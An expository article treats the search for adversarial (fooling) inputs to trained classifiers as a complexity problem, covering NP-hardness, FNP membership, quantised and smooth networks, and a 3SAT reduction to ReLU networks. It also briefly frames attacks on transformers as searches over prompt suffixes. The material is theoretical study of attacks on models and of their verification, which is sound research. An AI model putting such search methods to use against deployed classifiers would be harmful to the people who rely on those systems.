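# How hard it is to find an input that fools a trained classifier: adversarial examples as a search problem

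## Fooling inputs and the classes of search problems

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers usually train a classifier by fitting its rules to labelled examples rather than writing them by hand. A change to the input that is too small for a person to notice can change the label a trained classifier returns. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, or a fooling input. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) traces the discovery to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, in which changes that people could not see made the best image classifiers of the day give wrong labels with high confidence.

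Given a trained classifier, an input and an allowed distance, can a program quickly find a fooling input whenever one exists? Knowing that fooling inputs exist does not show how to find them. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computing they need, has precise terms for such questions.

### A four-pixel example

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. An example image has four pixels in two rows, with both top pixels at brightness 0.6 and both bottom pixels at 0.5. The classifier should return "edge" if the two rows differ enough in brightness and "flat" otherwise.

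A ReLU network can do this. Each of its units computes a weighted sum z of its inputs (plus a constant) and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Let t be the total brightness of the top row minus that of the bottom row. One unit outputs max(0, t), a second outputs max(0, −t), and the network adds the two and subtracts 0.3 to get a score. A positive score means "edge". For the image above, t is 0.2, so the score is −0.1 and the label is "flat". Brightening each top pixel by 0.05 and darkening each bottom pixel by 0.05 raises t to 0.4 and the score to 0.1. The label changes to "edge", so the new image is a fooling input.

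A norm is a rule for expressing the size of a change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.05. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, here 0.1, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, here 0.2. Whoever poses the problem picks a norm and a distance ε, and the allowed region is every image within ε of the original. For this image, a fooling input exists as soon as ε exceeds 0.025 in the ℓ∞ norm, but only once ε exceeds 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.1 in the ℓ1 norm.

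A simple search can fail even on this toy example. With ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can move by up to 0.1 independently of the others, so t can take any value from −0.2 to 0.6. The score is |t| − 0.3. A program that starts at a random image in the region and keeps nudging pixels to raise the score will succeed if t starts out positive. If t starts out negative, the program gets stuck at t = −0.2, where the score is still −0.1, and misses a fooling input that exists elsewhere in the region.

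A more careful program treats positive and negative t as separate cases. Within each case the score is a linear function of the pixels, and the highest point of a linear function over a box is easy to find. The same method works for any ReLU network, because fixing which units are on (z above 0) and which are off leaves a linear function. But a network with k units has up to $2^k$ on-off patterns, which for 300 units is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The hard question is whether some cleverer method can always avoid going through them all.

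### Deciding, finding and checking

Complexity theorists distinguish two versions of a task. In a decision problem, the output is yes or no, such as whether the allowed region contains a fooling input. In a search problem, the output is a solution or a report that there is none. An instance is one particular case of either problem, with all its numbers filled in, and its size n is the number of bits needed to write it down. For fooling inputs, the instance includes every weight in the network.

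An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists treat this as the meaning of "fast". The standard is crude because it includes algorithms that take $n^{100}$ steps, which are useless, but it excludes ones that try $2^n$ possibilities.

The standard illustration is 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for logic formulas of a restricted form. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause comes out true. For example:

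(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

Setting a and b to false and c to true satisfies all three clauses, which anyone can confirm by reading them. With 300 variables, checking an assignment is still quick, but there are $2^{300}$ possible assignments, as many as there are on-off patterns for 300 ReLU units.

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. For the problem of whether a fooling input exists, the proof is the fooling input itself. The algorithm checks it by running the network on it, comparing its label with the original input's, and measuring the distance between the two inputs. The problem must be stated with some care for this check to work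 with exact numbers. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve the problem on its own doesn't need the proof. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal.

The class coNP contains the decision problems in which every "no" answer has a short, checkable proof, whereas in NP every "yes" answer has one. The typical coNP problem is deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. A single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm a "yes" for every unsatisfiable formula. Similarly, a single image proves that a classifier has a fooling input, but a proof that none exists has to cover the whole allowed region. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a fooling input exists is among the hardest problems in NP,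 and deciding whether none exists is among the hardest in coNP.

"Hardest" is defined here by reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of instances of A into instances of B that preserves the answer. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, because any instance of A can be translated into an instance of B and solved that way. For example, 3SAT reduces to the problem of finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses to introduce P versus NP. The translation of the formula above has one "person" for each of its nine clause entries. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as a and "not a" would. A group of three mutual friends then contains one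 entry from each clause, and making those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields such a group. So a fast method for finding groups of friends would also give a fast method for solving 3SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete. Later researchers could therefore prove a new problem NP-hard with one reduction from 3SAT, and they have done so for tens of thousands of problems, including the search for fooling inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repeats the reduction from satisfiability to ReLU networks. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do.

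### FP, FNP and TFNP

P and NP contain only yes-or-no problems, but knowing that a fooling input exists does not give an attacker that input. The corresponding classes for search problems are FP and FNP, where F stands for "function".

Let R(x, y) mean that y is a solution to instance x. The search problem belongs to FNP if y is at most polynomially longer than x and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether R(x, y) holds. FP is the subset of FNP problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm, given only x, either finds a solution or reports that there is none. When theorists describe a search as "only known to be in FNP", they mean that solutions are easy to check but nobody has found a fast way to produce them, though one may exist.

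Textbooks define FP in two ways. Some restrict it to functions, which have exactly one correct output per input, such as the sum of two numbers. Others use it for relations, as above, where an instance may have many solutions and any one of them will do. The second definition suits fooling inputs better, since a region that contains one often contains a great many. Some definitions based on relations also drop the requirement of fast checking, so they include problems whose solutions can't always be checked. For example, let x be a computer program, let 0 always count as a solution, and let 1 count as a solution only if x eventually halts. Finding a solution is trivial (write 0), but no algorithm can check the solution 1 for every program. The checking requirement keeps FP inside FNP, so that comparing the two classes makes sense.

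FP equals FNP exactly when P equals NP. If FP equals FNP, then P equals NP, because a program that finds solutions also determines whether any exist. For the converse, if a fast program could decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, we could use it to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time. In the formula above, setting a to false leaves "b or c", which is satisfiable, so a stays false. Setting b to false as well leaves c, which is still satisfiable, so b stays false too. Setting c to false makes the first clause fail, so c must be true. This produces a complete solution with three yes-or-no questions. A formula with n variables would take n questions, after a first one to confirm that a solution exists.

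The same trick finds fooling inputs. The search cuts the allowed region in half along one pixel, checks whether the first half contains a fooling input, keeps that half if it does and the other half if not, and repeats. If each pixel has 256 possible brightness levels, at most eight checks per pixel leave a single image. Finding a fooling input is therefore not much harder than deciding whether one exists, provided the deciding program can handle boxes of any shape. But Bellare and Goldwasser showed in 1994, under standard assumptions, that for some other NP problems, a fast way to decide whether a solution exists would not give a fast way to find one.

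TFNP, which Megiddo and Papadimitriou defined in 1989, is the part of FNP in which every instance has at least one solution. One example is splitting a whole number into its prime factors, since every number has a factorization. Another is finding two items in the same box, given a rule that assigns n + 1 items to n boxes. Such a pair must exist, but finding it may take very long if a short program describes the rule and n is extremely large. Some problems in TFNP are hard if standard cryptography is secure, but they are unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. The search for a fooling input does not ordinarily belong to TFNP, because a fooling input may not exist. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.02 in the ℓ∞ norm, t stays between 0.12 and 0.28, so there is no fooling input.

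### One algorithm for every network

Fooling inputs are easy to find "in general" if a single algorithm can take any network, input and distance and always finish in polynomial time. Because the problem is NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. This is true even if the slow instances are rare, or are networks that no engineer would train, such as one whose weights encode a difficult 3SAT formula.

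An attacker, by contrast, has a fixed network and needs a method that works only on that network, perhaps on most inputs rather than all. Complexity classes are of little help here because they describe how running time grows across an infinite family of instances, not how long it takes to attack a single network. Once the network is fixed, its number of units k is a constant, and so is $2^k$. Going through every on-off pattern and solving a linear problem for each one then counts as polynomial time, since only the input and the distance can still grow. By that measure every individual ReLU network is easy to attack, including those for which the procedure would take billions of years. To learn whether the search takes a minute or a century, the attacker has to run it or find structure in the network that shortens it.

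### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Two results from the autumn of 2026 are close enough to P versus NP to cause confusion.

The first concerns 3SAT itself. For decades many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant δ above zero. In October Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm found by one of the company's internal AI models. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but the running time can still be far more than polynomial. 3SAT remains NP-complete, with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The discovery also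 doesn't help anyone solve a formula today. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Lower bounds in older papers that rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support, but proofs of NP-hardness are unaffected.

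The second result is that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November. The result concerns two polynomials in the entries of a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products with alternating plus and minus signs, and is easy to compute. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit built only from additions, multiplications and constants needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

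This does not settle P versus NP. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, while ordinary computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, so algebraic circuits could be much weaker. In a 24 November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow judged P versus NP to be "far out of reach for man or machine" and pointed out that the new theorem does not imply even its counterpart for ordinary logic circuits.

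Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, is more hopeful. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and the VP ≠ VNP proof raised it to 96%. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". This was prompted by a new lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication requires, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. But that bound is also for algebraic circuits, so it does not answer Fortnow's objection.

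Whether P = NP may matter less to someone attacking or defending a classifier than the question's fame suggests. A proof that P = NP would put the search for fooling inputs in FP, but the algorithm might be too slow to use. *Computational Complexity* notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the instances people care about.

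## Stating the search so that a solution can be checked

An instance of the search is a triple (f, x, ε), where f is a classifier, x is an input and ε is a distance in a chosen norm. The relation R((f, x, ε), x′) holds when x′ is a solution, meaning that x′ lies within ε of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x). To be in FNP, the search must have short solutions and a fast way to check R. Whether it meets both conditions depends on details that an informal description leaves out, such as whether a pixel may take any real value.

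### Which changes and labels count

An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, such as "speed limit 80" for a stop sign. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* covers both cases with a set C(x) of labels that count as success. In an untargeted attack, C(x) contains every label except f(x), and in a targeted attack it contains only the target label. A program for targeted attacks can also carry out untargeted ones by trying each label other than f(x), which takes at most 999 runs for a classifier with 1,000 labels. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete in both cases.

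The choice of norm matters little, as long as a program can compare distances exactly. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, this takes only subtraction, addition and comparison. The ℓ2 distance may be irrational because it is a square root, but the program can compare its square with ε². Similarly, for other ℓp norms where p is a small whole number, it can compare the sum of the p-th powers of the changes with εᵖ. For p = 1.5, those powers can be irrational, and Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that nobody knows how to compare sums of such numbers in polynomial time.

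The true label plays no part in R, which compares the classifier's answer on x′ with its own answer on x. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what f(x′) has to disagree with:

- f(x), the classifier's original answer ("prediction change", as in R);
- c(x), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
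- c(x′), the true label of the changed input ("error region").

All three coincide if f labels x correctly and no change within the allowed region alters the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for a photograph and a change too small to see, but they can fail badly elsewhere. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed rules that output "yes" for a string of bits exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 4 bits, and a learned rule depends on those 4 and 96 others. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's output on a random string takes about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching a string on which the learned rule is wrong takes at most 5, so prediction change makes the rule look ten times as robust as it is. Prediction change can also understate robustness, because a learned rule identical to the true one has no errors to find, yet flipping enough bits still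 changes its output.

Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition, because it is the only one that guarantees x′ is misclassified. Its serious drawback for a search problem is that checking a solution requires c(x′), and if anyone had a fast program for c, there would be little reason to train f. Solutions remain checkable under the other two definitions. The corrupted-instance definition requires only c(x), which a person can supply once as part of the instance, and prediction change requires no true label.

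### One check against 10^3780 candidates

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, three per pixel. Each value is stored in 8 bits, giving 256 levels from 0 to 255. A common choice of ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each value move up or down by as many as 8 levels. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 255, each value has 17 options, so there are about $17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$ candidate images.

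Checking one candidate takes 3,072 subtractions and one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output). A computer making a billion checks per second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4 \times 10^{26}$ candidates by now. But the number of candidates alone doesn't make the search hard. A classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the pixels has just as many candidates, and the sign of each pixel's weight determines the best change to that pixel.

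### Fixed-precision inputs

Membership in FNP is easiest to prove when every input has a limited number of digits, as inputs do on real computers. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* calls a set of inputs "fixed-size fixed-precision" if some number of bits ν is enough to write down any input in the set, and any two different inputs are at least some distance μ > 0 apart. Most image formats qualify, as do lists of 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. The set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not, because fractions can have arbitrarily many digits and lie arbitrarily close together.

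In such a set a solution is short. For the colour image above, x′ takes 24,576 bits, exactly as many as x.

The algorithm also has to run f exactly, and the number of digits this takes depends on the type of network. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its incoming values by constants and adds the results. If the weights are fractions, each layer adds only about as many digits to the values as it takes to write down that layer's weights, so the total stays polynomial in the size of the network. A network that squared its values would double the number of digits at every layer, and a one-digit number could grow to about a trillion digits after 40 layers.

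The argument assumes only that f runs in polynomial time, so it covers decision trees and also networks with any kind of unit, as long as the networks run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If f takes longer than polynomial time, so does the check. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* shows that if evaluating f is a problem in some class A, then deciding whether a fooling input exists is in $NP^A$, which is NP with a checker that can solve any problem in A in one step.

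### Real-valued inputs and the activation pattern

Many exact solvers and most of the theory treat pixels as real numbers instead. The argument above then has a gap, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and a checker can't finish reading such a solution. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. To show that it is in NP, they proposed guessing x′ and running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that this argument fails without a limit on the length of x′, which Katz and colleagues had not given.

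Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by instead guessing the wrong label j that the classifier is to return and the activation pattern, a list of k bits recording which of the k units are on. ("Guess" is the usual word for a proof supplied from outside, which we only have to show how to check, not how to find.) The check has three steps.

1. Replace every unit that is on by its weighted sum z, and every unit that is off by 0. The score of each label is now a linear function of x′.
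2. Collect the conditions on x′. It must lie in the allowed region, every "on" unit must have z ≥ 0, and every "off" unit must have z ≤ 0. In the ℓ∞ norm all of these are linear inequalities.
3. Among the points that meet these conditions, find the largest lead of label j over the original label f(x). The guess is correct if the lead is above zero.

Step 3 is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. A label change normally requires one score to be strictly greater than another, but linear programs allow only "greater than or equal to". Maximising the lead avoids this problem. Wurm breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in the list, so a lead of exactly zero is enough if j comes before f(x).

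In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the pattern "on, off" covers the images with positive t. The linear program raises t to its maximum of 0.6, where the score is 0.3, so this pattern proves that a fooling input exists. The best score is −0.1 for "off, on" and −0.3 for the other two patterns, which force t = 0. A checker given "on, off" does not need to examine the other three patterns.

This settles the decision problem, but a search problem in FNP requires finding the fooling input itself. Sälzer and Lange use the standard fact that if a linear program has only fractions as coefficients and has an optimal solution, then some optimal solution has polynomial length. So any region that contains fooling inputs contains at least one that is short enough to write down, even though most of the others have endless decimals. If R accepts only solutions up to that length, the search is in FNP,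 and every instance that had a solution still has one.

The proof carries over to any piecewise linear unit, since the guess can include which piece each unit is on. For the ℓ1 norm, a few extra variables keep the problem linear. For the ℓ2 norm, the last step is to find the point in a flat-sided region nearest to x, which can also be done in polynomial time.

### Classifying questions by their quantifiers

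Wurm's September 2026 paper derives this result from a much older one. The language of real addition consists of statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons, and the words "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output y can be written in this language as "(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0)". Joining these statements for all the units describes the whole network in a formula whose length is proportional to the network's size.

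A fooling input exists exactly when there exist an input x′ and unit outputs y that satisfy this formula, where x′ is in the allowed region and has a label other than f(x). Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such statements depends on how often the quantifiers "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀) alternate at the front. A single block of "there exists" puts the problem in NP, and a single block of "for all" puts it in coNP. The activation-pattern argument is the NP case, and Wurm remarks that researchers had been reproving it for a decade.

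A statement of the form "there exists τ such that for all x" belongs one level higher, in a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. A proposed τ is short, but checking it is itself a coNP problem. Statements that begin with "for all" and continue with "there exists" belong to the mirror-image class $\Pi_2^P$. These classes and the ones with more alternations make up the polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe that every level is strictly larger than the one below. For ReLU networks, Wurm's classification includes these questions:

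| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input in the region get a different label? | ∃x′ | NP-complete |
| Do all inputs in the region keep their label? | ∀x′ | coNP-complete |
| Does raising one chosen input never lower the output? | ∀x ∀x′ | coNP-complete |
| Does some patch, with pixels from a finite list of values, force one label on every image? | ∃τ ∀x | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
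| Does every input have some small change that fools the classifier? | ∀x ∃τ | in $\Pi_2^P$, hardness open |
| Can some small error in the weights, with some input, give an unsafe output? | ∃θ ∃x | ∃ℝ-complete |

The patch in the fourth row overwrites a fixed part of the image, like a sticker, and has to work whatever the rest of the image shows. One forward pass can't confirm that a patch works, because it might still fail on another image. Wurm concludes that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method that makes only polynomially many calls to an exact solver for ordinary fooling inputs can decide in every case whether a working patch exists. If the patch may take any real values, the problem is still in $\Sigma_2^P$, but whether it is as hard is an open question. The same upper bound applies when the attacker adds one small change to every image instead of covering part of it.

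This argument applies only when the change must work on every image. If it only has to work on 10,000 listed images, the checker can run the network on each one, and the search is back in FNP. This is closer to how researchers usually test such changes, since they look for one that fools the network on most inputs in a sample.

In the last row of the table, the weights vary as well as the input, as they might after a fault in a memory chip. Sontag's theorem doesn't apply here because multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown value makes the statement nonlinear. The class ∃ℝ ("the existential theory of the reals") includes all of NP and contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Solutions to such systems can need exponentially many digits, and nobody knows of short proofs that could always replace them. Wurm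 proves that the weight problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose units output their weighted sums unchanged, for which the fixed-weight version is a single linear program. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the permitted errors shrink like any fixed power of 1/P for a network with P weights. The proof requires some stored weights to serve two connections each, as weights in image classifiers often do.

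### Smooth units in exact arithmetic

Some networks use smooth units instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, which outputs $e^z/(e^z + 1)$. Smooth curves like this one aren't made of finitely many linear pieces, so there is no activation pattern to guess. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) report in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that for many common non-linear units, it is ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether some input in one region produces an output in another.

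It is not clear whether any algorithm, however slow, can solve the problem exactly for sigmoid networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that exact verification of networks with sigmoid and similar units is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote. The answer would be yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true, and *Verisig* (2018) uses the conjecture this way for sigmoid networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, still describe decidability for smooth units as resting on "contested hypotheses".

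A program can search a closed box of inputs for a fooling input by evaluating the network on finer and finer grids, with more and more digits. It might run forever only if the largest lead that a wrong label achieves anywhere in the box is exactly zero (a tie). If that lead is above zero, the program will eventually confirm a fooling input. If it is below zero, the program can eventually rule one out, using a bound on how fast the scores change between grid points.

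A small tolerance removes this case. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if all outputs stay more than 2δ away, with no instances in between. This version is NP-complete for the sigmoid and nearly every other smooth unit in use, even if no layer has more than six units. A sigmoid network on an actual computer also rounds its values, so the argument for fixed-precision inputs applies to it directly. The worry about undecidability concerns only an idealised network that does not round.

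### Solutions and checks of exponential length

Henzinger and colleagues (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that a verification problem for quantised networks, which store their numbers rounded to a few bits each, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result has caused confusion because PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so rounding seemed to make verification much harder.

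Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, traced the extra difficulty to two features that must occur together. One is bit-vector specifications, which describe the permitted inputs and outputs by conditions on individual bits, such as "the first four bits of each pixel stay as they are". The other is that the instance contains a network with exact weights and, separately, the number of bits to round to. It takes only seven digits to specify 1,000,000-bit numbers, but a single pixel value then takes a million bits to write down. Solutions can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance, which violates the first requirement of FNP.

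With both features, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, and also for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. Polynomial memory is enough because a machine can read all the numbers in parallel from the lowest bit upwards, storing little more than the carries. The exact complexity for floating-point numbers in general is an open question. If either feature is missing, the problem is NP-complete. In particular, Alsmann and colleagues show that it stays NP-complete for a network already stored in 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, under either kind of specification. Finding an input that fools a quantised network on a phone is therefore still a search problem in FNP.

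In other problems the solution is short but the check takes too long. A program may apply a network to its own output again and again, as when a neural controller steers a vehicle step by step. Bournez and colleagues studied ReLU networks with at most four units per layer that map four numbers to four numbers. Given a box of starting points, they asked whether any of them reaches a target region within T applications. The complexity depends on how the instance states T:

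- If it writes T as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete, because the instance is then at least as long as the run.
- If it writes T in ordinary digits, the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which solutions and checks may be exponentially long. Ten digits are enough to ask for a billion applications.
- If it sets no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly.

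For the proof, Bournez and colleagues built a network that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The coordinates of the current point store the machine's memory as base-4 digits, using only 1 and 3. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a ReLU network can tell them apart even though it computes only continuous functions. But most points in the box contain other digits, and some of these might reach the target by accident. To prevent this, the fourth coordinate rises above zero and stays there once the network reads a forbidden digit.

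Similar limits matter for transformers, the networks behind chatbots, because their input is text of any length. Suppose the allowed region consists of a given prompt followed by any further text. Without a limit on that text, the length of the shortest solution may not be polynomial in the size of the instance. A limit such as the model's maximum input length guarantees that it is, and one run on a text of that length takes polynomial time. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs once for every word or word fragment it produces, so the instance must also limit the length of the reasoning. Bournez and colleagues compare their result with that of Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), who showed that transformers can compute more as the number of reasoning steps grows.

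### Labels that only a person can give

An attacker who doesn't start from an existing image can use any picture that people would call a dog and the classifier calls a cat. Researchers call such pictures unrestricted adversarial examples. There is no original image x to stay close to, so a solution x′ must satisfy f(x′) ≠ c(x′), where c(x′) is the label people would give. Nobody has a polynomial-time program that computes c exactly, so the search isn't known to be in FNP, and arguably it isn't yet a search problem in the formal sense.

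Theorists can treat the person who supplies the true labels as an oracle, a black box that answers each question in a single step, and Diochnos and colleagues allow for attacks with this kind of access. In practice, each answer takes a person a few seconds, which limits an attacker to thousands of checks where a computer could make billions. People also don't always have an answer. Diochnos and colleagues mention experiments with images designed to confuse people who have little time to look, and "I do not know" is a plausible reply to such images.

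A second classifier could replace the person and make the check fast again. But then any input on which the two classifiers disagree would count as a solution, even if the second classifier is the one that is wrong.

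## Proving that the search is hard in the worst case

A reduction from 3SAT proves that finding a fooling input is NP-hard. It translates each formula into a ReLU network that has a fooling input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

A variable in a formula is either true or false, while a pixel can also take values in between. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let "not x" have the value 1 − x. If every variable is 1/2, the three entries of each clause add up to 3/2. A satisfied clause needs a total of only 1, so a network that only added up the entries would accept this uniform grey image as a solution to every formula, including formulas that have none. The translation has to prevent the network from accepting such in-between points as solutions.

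### Four units per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact translation with a single layer of ReLU units, though its main purpose is to show that the problem stays hard when random noise disturbs the weights. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, so the inputs fill a cube with one dimension per variable.

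A literal is a variable or a negated variable in a clause. Its value ℓ is x or 1 − x, and L is the mean of the three literal values in the clause. Each clause gets four units:

- three literal units, one per literal, which compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) and have output weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit, which computes ReLU(L − 1/3) and has output weight −1.

The output g of the network is the weighted sum of all these units.

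Suppose first that every variable is exactly 0 or 1. The unit for a true literal computes 1/2 and adds 1/3 to the output, while the unit for a false literal adds nothing. A clause with k true literals therefore gets k/3 from its literal units, and its overflow unit subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1. In total, a satisfied clause contributes 1/3, however many of its literals are true, and a violated clause contributes 0. Without the overflow unit, a clause with three true literals would contribute 1, enough to make up for two violated clauses elsewhere.

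For a formula with m clauses, g equals (m − u)/3 at an assignment that violates u of them. Soltanalian proves that g is no larger at any point between the corners of the cube than at the best corner, so the maximum of g over the cube is (m − u\*)/3, where u\* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

Here is a formula with two clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

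Its network has eight units. The table shows the output at four inputs, with the label "yes" if the output is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause | Second clause | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 | no |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | no |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 4/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | yes |

At the centre of the cube, every literal has the value 1/2, so all the literal units are off. L is 1/2 in both clauses, so each overflow unit computes 1/6 and the output is −1/3. The assignment (1, 1, 0) violates the second clause, and (1, 0, 0) satisfies both. Rounding the input (0.9, 0.1, 0) to the assignment (1, 0, 0) raises the output from 8/15 to 2/3.

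### Why rounding never lowers the output

Rounding sends every value of at least 1/2 to 1 and every smaller value to 0. To see how this changes the output, let δ be the distance from a variable to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of the three distances in a clause. Each clause's contribution simplifies in two steps.

1. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and |ℓ − 1/2| equals 1/2 − δ. A literal unit with its output weight therefore contributes (ℓ − δ)/3, and the three together contribute L − D/3.
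2. Subtracting the overflow unit replaces L with L − ReLU(L − 1/3), which is the smaller of L and 1/3.

The clause therefore contributes min(L, 1/3) − D/3. The term D/3 penalises in-between values, which keeps the grey image from passing as a solution. At the centre, min(L, 1/3) is 1/3 for every clause, but D is 3/2, so each clause contributes −1/6.

Rounding a point in the cube never lowers a clause's contribution. If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, the clause contributes 1/3, the most the formula can give at any point. If the rounded assignment violates the clause, all three literals rounded down to 0. Before rounding, each literal's value therefore equaled its δ, so L was D/3 and the contribution was min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3. This is never above 0, which is what the clause contributes after rounding. Soltanalian's proof adds up all the clauses before comparing, but the inequality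 holds for each clause separately.

This also makes the network hard to search with any program that improves its input by small steps. Within the region that rounds to a given corner of the cube, the output is highest at the corner itself. In the example, the network outputs 1/3 at (1, 1, 0) and no small change to the input raises that value, so a program that arrives there gets stuck, even though six of the eight corners are fooling inputs. With 300 variables, there are $2^{300}$ corners where a program can get stuck.

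### From the formula to a fooling input

For a formula with m clauses, the label switches from "no" to "yes" at an output of m/3 − 1/6, which is 1/2 when m = 2. This threshold is halfway between m/3, the maximum output for a satisfiable formula, and (m − 1)/3, the highest an unsatisfiable one can reach. The original input x is the centre of the cube, where the output is −m/6, so its label is "no" for every formula. With ε = 1/2 in the ℓ∞ norm, the allowed region is exactly the cube.

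If the formula is satisfiable, the corner for a satisfying assignment has output m/3 and is a fooling input. Conversely, suppose a search returns a fooling input, which may not be a corner. Its output is above m/3 − 1/6, and rounding it to a corner doesn't lower the output. If the rounded input leaves u clauses unsatisfied, its output is (m − u)/3, so u must be less than 1/2. Since u is a whole number, it must be 0, so the rounded input satisfies every clause.

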